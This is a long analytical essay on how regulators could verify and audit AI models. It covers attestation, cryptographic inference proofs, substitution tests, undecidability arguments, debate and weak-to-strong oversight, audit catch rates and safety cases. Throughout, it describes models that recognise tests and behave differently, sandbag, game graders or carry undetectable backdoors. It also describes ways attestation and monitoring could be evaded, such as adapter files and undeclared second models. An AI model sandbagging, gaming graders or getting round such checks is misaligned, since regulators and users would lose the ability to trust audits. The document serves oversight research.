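In May 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported exhaust measurements they had taken with portable instruments while driving three diesel cars on American roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it on the road too.

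The EPA explained the difference in a notice of violation on 18 September 2015. Software in the cars used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to recognise an official test, and it ran the full emission controls only during the test. The notice covered about 482,000 cars. Volkswagen had spent more than a year blaming technical faults. According to the EPA, the company admitted the truth only after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 models without an adequate explanation.

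Researchers found the discrepancy in Volkswagen's emissions by measuring them outside the laboratory, without reading the cars' code. Regulators needed the power to withhold approval to learn the cause. An AI regulator can likewise test the public service through ordinary customer accounts. But Volkswagen's cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, so a check that the software was identical would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, confirming that the inspected model is the one in use would not reveal whether it recognises tests and behaves differently during them.

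### Huawei's source code

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, opened its Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, England, in 2010. Huawei owns and funds the centre, whose security-cleared staff examine the source code of equipment for British networks. An oversight board chaired by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reports on the evaluation centre's work.

In July 2018 the board wrote that it could give only limited assurance that the risks to national security had been sufficiently mitigated. Its March 2019 report offered no more assurance. One reason was poor engineering. For example, a single product contained 70 full copies of four versions of the same encryption library. The NCSC did not attribute the defects to interference by the Chinese state.

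Another reason was that the centre couldn't match the code to the equipment. A compiler turns source code into the binary program that a machine runs. To confirm that a binary came from the code they have read, inspectors compile the code themselves and compare the result with that binary. Huawei's build process was too disorderly for them to do this at scale. The board concluded that, until Huawei fixed it, nobody could be confident that the centre had examined the source code for the software in British networks.

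Years of access to source code therefore gave much less assurance than they appeared to. Testing the equipment in use would not have settled the matter either, because a hidden flaw may do nothing until an attacker uses it. Someone examining an AI model has one advantage over the staff in Banbury, because a developer copies the model's weights from machine to machine without compiling them, so they can be compared exactly. The programs that serve the model still have to be compiled, so they present the same problem as Huawei's code.

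### From a hash to an attested server

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, called a hash. The common function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one weight produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to build a second file with the same hash. Nobody can work back from the hash to the weights, so a developer can publish the hash without revealing the model. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that developers give an independent body a hash of every checkpoint.

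A hash is useful only to someone who can compare it with a file, and customers can't see the files on a company's servers. Attestation is meant to close this gap. It is a signed statement by a piece of hardware about the software or weights it is running. Suppose a developer has a model with a trillion weights of two bytes each, which makes a file of two terabytes:

1. The examiner, on the developer's premises, runs a hashing program on the copy under test. The examiner should not accept a hash from the developer, who could supply that of a different file.
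2. The regulator registers the hash together with the test report.
3. The developer writes a serving program that hashes the weights when it starts and stops if the result differs from the registered one. The examiner reads this program, compiles it and checks that the binary matches, which is the step that failed at Banbury.
4. The server starts in a protected mode. Its processor hashes the serving program before running it, and stores the result where the program can't change it. The program then checks the weights.
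5. The regulator sends the server a fresh random number. The processor signs a message containing that number, the hash of the serving program and an encryption key for the connection. It signs with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer can vouch for.
6. The regulator checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved one. The random number rules out a recording of an old message. The encryption key shows that the connection ends inside the machine that signed.

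If every check succeeds, the regulator has good evidence that this machine loaded the inspected weights. The graphics processors that do most of the arithmetic must attest in a similar way.

The evidence depends on the hardware. As Song objects, attestation moves the trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware and ties the scheme to particular chip models. Physical attacks are a more serious weakness here, because the inspected party often has the machine in its own building. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack, TEE.fail, that reads a server's memory traffic with equipment costing less than $1,000. They recovered attestation keys from up-to-date Intel processors, and someone with such a key can forge the signature in step 5. A regulator would therefore also want seals, cameras or unannounced visits.

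Even with perfect hardware, the hash of the weights misses many changes that matter:

| Change after the inspection | Does the hash of the weights change? | What could reveal the change |
|---|---|---|
| A new system prompt | No | A hash of the prompt and other settings |
| A new tool, such as web access | No | A hash of the tool settings, though not of the websites it reaches |
| A safety classifier switched off | No | A hash of the classifier and its settings, or test requests that it should block |
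| Fine-tuning that rewrites the weights | Yes | The hash itself |
| Fine-tuning stored in a separate file | No | A serving program that refuses unregistered files |
| A second, undeclared model | No | Attestation of every server, and records of computing use |

Fine-tuning in a separate file is easy to overlook. Developers often leave the original weights *W* untouched and store two small matrices, *A* and *B*. The server then computes with

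W′ = W + BA

The file containing *W* still has the registered hash, although the model may behave quite differently.

An undeclared second model is the hardest to detect, because attestation covers only the machine the regulator queries. A company could keep one server running the declared model for inspections and use other machines for everyone else. Apple addressed a version of this problem in 2024 with its Private Cloud Compute service. An iPhone sends a request only to a server that can attest to running software listed in a public log, so every customer's device performs the check. This wouldn't help with a model that only the developer's staff use, because the developer controls their devices. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing power. An auditor could then compare the chips in use with the declared workloads, but a second model that used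 1% of the company's capacity would probably go unnoticed.

Hashes also change for harmless reasons, such as when developers correct faults or compress weights to save money. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. If every new hash cancelled an approval, a company that updated its model weekly would seldom have a valid approval. A regulator would need a rule about which changes require a full test, a short test or only a notice. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders can replicate a test only if they have lasting access to the same version, and they could use the old registered hash to confirm that they have it.

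### Proving which weights produced an answer

Cryptography offers a way to check an answer without trusting the hardware. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights *W*, which binds it to them much as a hash does. When a user sends a prompt *x* and receives an answer *y*, the developer also produces a proof that

y = F(W, x, r)

where *F* is the model's computation and *r* is the random seed for choosing words. The proving program turns every multiplication and rounding step into equations, and the verifier checks random combinations of them. A false step anywhere makes these checks fail with overwhelming probability. The proof is "zero-knowledge" if it reveals nothing about the weights except that the statement is true. The verifier must also compare the commitment with the registered one, a step that *NanoZK* (2026) lists explicitly. Otherwise the proof shows only that some model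 produced the answer.

Until recently these proofs were practical only for small models. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) rated them as still requiring research, and none of the four vendors it studied offered them. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which proves computations of Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose 400.7 billion weights are public. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes FlashProve and a rival system of Solberg's own. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses similar mathematics to prove a model's score on a test.

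| System | Largest model measured | Measured cost | Does it hide the weights? | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion weights | About 111 tokens a second on one H100 chip | Yes | Solberg |
| Sable | About 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No | Solberg |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes per answer | Yes | Solberg |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations on 512 tokens | Yes, by design | Liang and colleagues |

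FlashProve's result on Maverick is less dramatic than the model's size suggests, because Maverick uses only 16.15 billion of its weights for any one token. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a passage of 1,024 tokens and checks only the next token. It doesn't check random word choice, and it still passes if a company cuts a reply short. Solberg has an interest in pointing this out, but he also credits FlashProve with smaller proofs and better secrecy than Sable's. Song reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as an ordinary server takes to read the same text.

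Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its model normally and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. It checks every word of a reply, including random choices. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them all. Sable is therefore suitable for models whose weights are already public. Each proof is 134.8 MiB, which an auditor can handle but a phone user would not want with every message.

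Few of these speeds have been independently confirmed. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) re-ran one prover on a model with 0.27 billion weights and got 57.1 tokens a minute on an ordinary processor, or 89% of the published rate. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Attestable, a start-up with $20 million in funding, claims to have made such proofs practical, but its benchmarks are early results from one chip.

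Arithmetic is another obstacle, because proofs need exact integers and commercial servers use floating-point numbers, whose rounding can vary with the order of the calculations. Solberg's program converts a model into an integer version and always produces the same file from the same weights, so an examiner could convert the inspected weights and register the hash of the result. But the integer version of his main test model agrees with the original on the most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions. A developer would have to serve the integer version, and an examiner would have to test it as well as the original.

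Song tries to avoid this by leaving the commercial server as it is and proving only a random sample of its work. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, *k* samples catch it with probability

1 − (1 − σ)^*k*

With σ at one half, the probability that all 105 samples miss is about 2^−105. Song wants a margin this large because a dishonest company could keep generating proofs until the sample missed. Even after 2^64 attempts, it would have only about a one in two trillion chance of success. The threshold is a weakness because, at the default setting, a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% multiplies the computation needed for proving by about 6.6. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its main measured proof, on a model with 0.6 billion weights, took 450 seconds.

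Anchuri and colleagues give up more certainty for speed. The server commits to all of its activations. The verifier picks one output value, checks that it follows from the values feeding into it, then picks one of those at random and repeats the check until it reaches the input. Generating the proof takes milliseconds. The method is designed to detect a substantially different model, so a lightly fine-tuned one might pass. It also currently reveals some internal values. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extends a related approach, proofs of randomly chosen layers, to a model with 70 billion weights, but that result comes from a single run.

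A regulator could use sampling in a simpler way by demanding proofs for only a few answers. The company would first commit to a record of every answer it gave. The regulator would then choose some at random, so the company couldn't know in advance which ones it would have to prove. At FlashProve's speed, proving a passage of 1,024 tokens takes about nine seconds, so a thousand checks would occupy one chip for less than three hours. This would work only if the record were complete, and answers from a second model used by staff might never appear in it.

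### Proofs about a test or about training

The most useful part of the protocol in Liang and colleagues is that the developer commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the test questions. The developer therefore can't train the model on the questions or switch to a different model after seeing them. The developer then returns a score with a proof that the committed weights produced it. In principle, a European regulator could check a result this way while the weights stayed in California. The published times were calculated by adding up times for separate operations on synthetic numbers, not by timing one complete proof of a real model. Examiners would also learn much less from a score than from the transcripts they rely on to spot cheating.

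Proving how a company trained a model takes far longer. Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, an earlier system that needs 882 seconds to prove each training step of an image model with 10.1 million weights. At that rate, a million steps would take about 28 years, and Maverick has roughly 40,000 times as many weights. Inspectors still have to use files and interviews to check a developer's claim that it excluded certain data from training.

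### Comparing the outputs

Statistical tests require no cooperation from the company. An auditor sends prompts to the public service and checks whether the answers look like those of the named model. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a good test must rarely accuse an honest provider, rarely miss a substitution, and keep working when the provider takes countermeasures.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of Meta's published weights. Compression or a software fault can also change outputs, so the differences don't prove that the providers were dishonest. But they show that a model's name is weak evidence of what a customer receives.

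*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate honest variation from substitution. It runs each answer through the claimed model and computes

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here *sₜ* is the surprisal of the token at position *t*, which is higher when the model gives that token a lower probability. *Hₜ* is the average surprisal the model predicts at that position, and *σₜ²* is the variance. Legitimate settings, such as more random word choice, shift the scores of all the answers together. The test corrects for that shift, then counts the answers that still score above 3.

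On 26 services that appeared honest, API-TAIL's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. The researchers then simulated providers that took 10% of their answers from another model. With 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Under the same conditions, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test detected no substitutions in the settings where the researchers compared the two. However, API-TAIL failed completely, even with 400 requests, in one setting where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served by its own developer. Developers often keep an older version running, so a regulator would have to take this failure seriously.

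The test needs the weights of the claimed model, so the public can use it only on open models. An examiner with white-box access to a closed model could run the scoring on the developer's machines. A government without that access could save answers from the inspected version and compare later answers with them, but this is a weaker test.

Rare substitution is hard to detect with any of these methods. If a company diverts 1% of requests to another model, a random sample of 200 answers has an 87% chance of including at least one from that model, but one odd answer in 200 is not enough evidence to accuse anyone. At the worst measured false-alarm rate, weekly tests of an honest service would produce three or four false alarms a year. A positive result justifies demanding an inspection, but it shouldn't lead directly to a penalty.

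### Does the code have to be public?

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that publishing source code is not enough for accountability, because code is hard to analyse and publication doesn't prove that the published program made a particular decision. The paper also argues that publication is unnecessary, because an agency can commit to its rules in advance and later prove that it followed them. In one of its examples, the American visa lottery, the government could commit to its selection program before the draw, and every applicant could then verify that the draw had followed it.

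Later evidence strongly supports the first half of the argument. The Huawei centre had the code but still couldn't confirm that the networks were running it. Even access to the weights may not be enough, because Goldwasser and colleagues describe backdoors that can't be detected.

The second half has become more plausible for large models since FlashProve, but it has a limit that the lottery example does not show. The rule of a fair lottery is short enough to write down, so a proof that the government followed it answers most of an applicant's questions. Nobody can write down a comparable rule for safe behaviour by a language model, so a proof that an answer came from the committed weights is reassuring only if someone has already inspected those weights and judged them acceptable.

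Examiners also need to read some code themselves, especially the program that loads the weights and the filters around the model. Developers could publish the loading program at little commercial risk, because it is small and reveals nothing about how they trained the model. Customers could then check that the servers they connect to run the inspected weights, although they would still depend on the examiners' judgement of what those weights can do.

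## Judging results that the examiners cannot fully check

A regulator may have full access to a closed model and proof that customers are using the same version, yet still not know what the test results mean. Examiners can interpret the results using ordinary expertise as long as they are more capable than the model in the field being tested. Their judgement becomes less reliable where the model is superhuman.

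Examiners may be unable to grade an advanced model's work. A chemist marks a model's answer by comparing it with what a good chemist would write. If the model is better at chemistry than the chemist, a correct answer may look wrong and a subtle error may look like an insight. The mark then measures how closely the model's answers match those of human experts, so the model loses marks wherever it is right and the experts are wrong.

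Examiners may also fail to anticipate the model's strategies. Astra found its own way through UK AISI's Zero Energy range, but the institute could still score the runs because control of a network is easy to observe. Sabotage is much harder to score. If a model weakens software in a way no examiner has thought of, the scoring program has no rule to catch it, and the run counts as clean.

Examiners also cannot easily find the upper limit of the model's ability. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on Zero Energy set only a minimum, because a model slightly more capable than the test requires would have got the same score as a far more capable one. Expert predictions are a poor substitute for a harder test, and UK AISI's own prediction for Zero Energy was wrong.

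### Outputs that are cheap to check

Examiners can sometimes verify work they could not have produced. For example, they could easily grade a model that was superhuman at factoring. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 works. For numbers many hundreds of digits long, no published method lets an ordinary computer find the factors in a reasonable time, but checking them still takes a fraction of a second.

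Other kinds of work vary a great deal in how easily an examiner can check them:

| Output | How an examiner checks it | Cost of the check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof in Lean | A small program checks every step | Low | Whether the formal statement matches the question |
| A working attack on a browser | Run it on a copy of the browser | Low | How it would fare against defenders who respond |
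| A faster version of a program | Run both versions on many inputs | Moderate | Rare inputs on which the new version fails |
| A security design | Pay skilled people to attack it | High, with no natural end | Attacks that nobody tried |
| A policy forecast | Wait for the event | Often years | Whether the forecaster was skilled or lucky |

One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a hundred failed attacks on a security design don't prove that it has none.

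Forecasts are even harder to check. Suppose a model estimates a 10% chance of a banking crisis in a given country next year, and the ministry's economists estimate 20%. What happens that year will provide almost no evidence about which estimate was right. Distinguishing a true rate of 10% from one of 20% with ordinary statistical confidence takes 70 or 80 independent cases, and a government has to decide long before it has that many.

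A regulator can ask for outputs in a form that is easier to check. For example, a developer whose model has written a security program could supply a machine-checked proof that the program never releases a password. In 2009 a team in Australia led by Gerwin Klein completed such a proof for seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code. The proof shows that the code meets its specification, on the assumption that the hardware behaves correctly, so it does not cover attacks through processor flaws. Someone also has to judge whether the specification describes the right behaviour. Leech and colleagues found the same gap in OpenAI's collection of Lean proofs. Examiners who use such methods can concentrate on that judgement and let a machine check the individual steps.

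### What the undecidability theorem rules out

Some theorists argue that no amount of skill or money would let examiners be sure about a superhuman system. The best-known version is by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever it would harm people and lets it run otherwise. Such a strategy needs a checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always finishes and correctly answers whether program *R*, given input *D*, will cause harm. They prove that this checker can't exist:

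1. Suppose that it does exist and works for every program and every input.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can determine, for all such pairs, whether *T* will eventually stop or run for ever. This is the halting problem.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and, if *T* ever stops, does something harmful.
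4. HaltHarm causes harm exactly when *T* stops.
5. The checker could therefore solve the halting problem by examining HaltHarm. Since nothing can solve the halting problem in general, the checker can't exist.

The last part of the argument assumes that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can run, including HaltHarm. If so, containing it in every case is also impossible. According to the paper, a related theorem means that people might not even be able to determine in general whether a machine is superintelligent.

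The proof is sound, but it concerns a single procedure that must be right about every possible program. People can still prove things about a particular program. For example, a program that only prints the number 4 will plainly stop. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this limit, writing that the practical consequence, at best, is a small but positive error rate, and that people use billions of programs every day without a formal guarantee of safety. Their proof assumes only that the machine can run arbitrary programs, not that it is intelligent, so it also applies to a laptop.

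Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, agree that nobody can verify an arbitrary model after the fact. They conclude that developers should build alignment into a system's architecture and guarantee that the system always stops after a finite number of steps. A language model behind a company's interface can easily meet the stopping condition, because each token takes a fixed amount of arithmetic and the server can cap the number of tokens. Checking every case is then possible in principle, so the regulator's obstacle is the amount of computation required rather than undecidability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 different prompts of 1,000 tokens, far too many to check.

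Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricted systems as a solution. They argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change needs general programming languages and the state of the world as its input, and current methods of formal proof can't handle either. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the objection to systems that rewrite themselves. He accepts that examiners could in principle check one fixed, finite system, though in the worst case the computation would take too long to finish. But he proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive the system's next change to itself. He argues that using a second AI as a supervisor doesn't help, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would be just as hard to verify.

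This is a single-author preprint with no experiments, and its theorems describe the hardest cases, which may not resemble a system that a company would build. Its point about self-modification still matters for policy. A government can respond by approving only one registered version of a model and by limiting the model's tools. These restrictions make the model less useful, and they would be a serious burden for a company whose system kept learning while in use. The theorems are a good reason to distrust anyone who offers a universal safety checker, but they don't justify giving up on assessing a particular model for a particular use.

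### Using AI to check AI

When people can't check a model's work by themselves, another AI system may be able to help. The simplest arrangement is a critic that looks for mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code written by ChatGPT. It caught more bugs than the human reviewers OpenAI had hired, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

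A critic helps only if the judge can tell a good criticism from a bad one. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes making this easier by having two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. If one debater lies, the other has a reason to expose the weakest step in the lie, and the judge needs to assess only that step. For example, if one model claims that a 10,000-line program contains no backdoor, its opponent might point to line 6,212, and the judge can then study that line instead of the whole program.

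Khan and colleagues (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024) tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. When the judges were weaker models, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, 2024) tried a wider range of tasks. Debate worked better than a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had read a text that the judge lacked. Results on other tasks, including mathematics, were mixed.

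That is a serious limit, because examiners of a superhuman model usually lack expertise, not just access to a document. A debater can quote a missing passage of a story but can't give an examiner ten years of training in cryptography. Debate also assumes that the truth is easier to defend than a lie, which may not hold when the honest argument is long and the false one is short and plausible.

Another line of research asks whether a strong model can learn to do better than the weak supervisor that trains it. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, many of which were wrong. They measured success by the share of the gap that the strong model recovered:

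recovered share = (*A* − *W*) / (*S* − *W*)

Here *W* is the weak supervisor's accuracy, *S* is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct answers, and *A* is its accuracy when it learns from the weak supervisor. If *W* is 60%, *S* is 90% and *A* is 75%, the strong model has recovered half of the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half on language tasks. It recovered much less when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, which is the task closest to how companies train their models. The experiment also provides little evidence about a model that detects its supervisor's weakness and exploits it.

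Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, had models of different strengths play games in which one side tried to deceive and the other to oversee, and rated the players on a scale like the one used in chess. They then estimated how often a chain of overseers, each supervising a somewhat stronger one, would succeed against a system rated 400 points above the first overseer. In chess, a player with that advantage would be expected to score about 91%. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate but only 10.0% for finding backdoors in code, and it fell further as the gap grew. Games are a crude model of a real audit, but the large difference between tasks is a reason not to rely on one success rate for AI oversight in general.

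AI agents already work as examiners, though the one in the AuditBench experiments of 2026 often used its tools poorly. Apollo's pilot with OpenAI points to another weakness, since a model in training can learn to produce answers that its grader scores highly. An AI grader known to favor confident prose could therefore reward that prose and miss the errors in it.

In all the experiments with debate and weak supervisors, the researchers already knew the right answers. A government can copy part of this method by mixing cases with known answers into the work it gives its AI reviewers. If the reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted faults, officials have a rough catch rate for faults of that kind. Officials should also avoid using a developer's own model to grade that developer's work, because they would be relying on the same company for both the work and the grade. An older model from another company,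 or one with published weights that officials can run themselves, would be weaker but easier to trust.

### How much a passed audit is worth

The catch rate matters more than it may appear to. Suppose that 2% of advanced models are dangerous, and that an audit catches 90% of those but also raises a false alarm on 5% of safe models. These figures are illustrative and don't come from any real audit. The chance that a cleared model is dangerous is

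*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)]

where *p* is the share of dangerous models, *c* the catch rate and *a* the false-alarm rate. Counting 1,000 imaginary models gives the same answer and is easier to follow. The last column shows what happens if the true catch rate is only 20%.

| Illustrative outcome for 1,000 models | Catch rate of 90% | Catch rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and flagged | 18 | 4 |
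| Dangerous but cleared | 2 | 16 |
| Safe but flagged | 49 | 49 |
| Safe and cleared | 931 | 931 |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | about 27% | about 8% |
| Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | about 0.2% | about 1.7% |

With the better audit, nearly three in four flagged models are safe, so a flag is a reason to examine a model more closely rather than ban it. A pass is quite useful, because it lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 2% to about 0.2%.

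With the poorer audit, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 2% to 1.7%, which is hardly worth the cost of the audit. Both audits clear 931 safe models, and the poorer one clears 947 models in total. Because nearly all of those are safe, an auditor who looked back at how many cleared models had caused no trouble could easily mistake the poorer audit for the better one.

Examiners seldom know which column applies to them. They can estimate the catch rate by planting flaws, but a capable model may hide its own flaws better than people hide the ones they plant. In UK AISI's contest, examiners couldn't reliably pick out the models that were deliberately underperforming. Evaluation awareness lowers the catch rate further, probably most for the models that are best at recognising tests.

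A second audit helps if it fails for different reasons from the first. If two fully independent audits each catch 90% of dangerous models, a model that passes both has about a 0.02% chance of being dangerous. If the auditors ask similar questions through the same interface, they will probably miss the same models, so the second audit adds little. A government with money for two audits would do better to commission one set of outside tests and one examination of the weights, training records and logs than to pay for the same tests twice.

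The 2% is uncertain too. There are only a few dozen frontier models, each new one differs from the last, and nobody has a count of the dangerous ones, so the rate can't be calculated. An official who thinks that a model with Astra's abilities has a 20% chance of being dangerous should still put the chance at about 17% after the model passes the poorer audit.

### Safety cases and the burden of proof

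In an ordinary audit, the release goes ahead if the examiners find no fault, even if their methods were too weak to find one. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to set out a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A gap in the argument is a reason to withhold approval. A developer that relied on a passed audit would have to show that the audit could have caught the danger, with evidence of how often audits of that kind catch such dangers.

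A safety case for Astra might start by claiming that criminals can't use the public version to break into company networks. The argument could be that classifiers block such requests, monitors catch the few that get through, and thieves can't obtain the weights. Each part needs its own evidence, such as the results of attempts to defeat the classifiers. An examiner doesn't have to match Astra at hacking to notice that the evidence covers only requests in English, or that the monitors don't run on one of the interfaces. Safety cases are therefore useful even when the system is stronger than its examiners, although the examiners may still be unable to check parts of the evidence.

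Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft with a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed from the start that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. A developer that has already announced a launch date has a similar reason to assume that its model is safe, so someone independent has to test the developer's argument.

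Brundage and colleagues describe how thorough that testing should be. Their four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, rank audits by how much confidence others can place in the conclusions. The costs are loose estimates, and the dates are what they thought possible in January 2026:

| Level | Length and access | What could escape the auditors | Rough cost | Possible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with black-box access and some internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
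| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with grey-box access, safety cases and staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, or tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several audit teams, attested hardware and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

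Auditors depend less on the company's word as the level rises. At AAL-1 they largely accept its statements. At AAL-2 they check most or all of its safety case but still assume that it isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-3 they verify every material part of the safety case directly, and at AAL-4 they design their checks on the assumption that a well-funded company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do, which would remove much of the advantage of withholding damaging information.

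They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their summary describes both AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible, but the detailed discussion calls AAL-3 at least very difficult and only AAL-4 "infeasible". The dates in the table depended on large investments beginning soon. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 resemble AAL-2 in several respects, but their evaluators work for four months on agreed claims, which is far short of having the authority to examine anything. The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that lasted less than a week were shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit.

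The levels mainly measure protection against mistakes and dishonesty by the company. A model that deceives its own developer is a separate problem. Even at AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues expect some uncertainty to remain about unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques. An AAL-4 audit could confirm that a company had not hidden any training runs or altered any logs, but the auditors might still be unable to tell whether a security design produced by the company's best model was sound.

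### Whether governments have the staff

The EU has the strongest legal powers but a small team to use them. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers began in August 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing Politico, gives 37. The Commission told a member of the European Parliament that over 40 of the Office's more than 140 staff work in the AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. That would double the unit, but 38 is so close to the unit's existing size that the figure may refer to current staff.

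If the unit divided 36 people equally among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, each company would get about seven. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI alone, to examine one kind of risk. The unit has also had trouble hiring and, according to tportal, had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Hiring contractors would only partly fill the gap, because the pool of qualified independent evaluators is, according to Lawfare, even thinner than the unit's staff.

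The American centre, CAISI, received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, that would pay for about ten AAL-2 audits, or AAL-3 oversight of two or three companies, with nothing left for research. A bill in the House of Representatives would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million.

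The centre has had trouble with leadership as well as money. Transformer rates its technical staff among the best in Washington and names Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, as its head of AI safety. But in April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had led the OpenAI experiment in which a weak model supervised GPT-4, so he was unusually well qualified to run a body that must judge systems stronger than its staff. His successor resigned within months, and the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre still had no permanent leader.

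UK AISI is much better funded than the American centre. Associated Press puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year. Transformer's ratio of almost six implies a little under $60 million. UK AISI began with £100 million, more than twice the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, and at least two of the Office's staff moved there in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The investment seems to have produced results. Transformer notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from the American centre. The comparison may be unfair to the Americans, who do some of their testing in classified settings.

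### Public or private examiners

Governments could leave more of this work to private auditors. Brundage and colleagues favour a market of accredited firms and non-profits, partly because they doubt that governments alone will be expert or fast enough. They would add a public "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, similar to the board that supervises the auditors of American public companies.

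*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) gives public examiners a larger role. It compares audits in nine settings, including aircraft, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the work themselves where the risks to outsiders were large and uncertain, checking was expensive, and the information was sensitive. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, public bodies help collect the evidence and judge it themselves. Advanced AI shares several of these features, so the paper recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical evaluations, especially those with grey-box or white-box access. Private firms could handle black-box tests and audits of governance and security under public supervision. In large jurisdictions such as the EU and the United States, the public body might need hundreds of employees.

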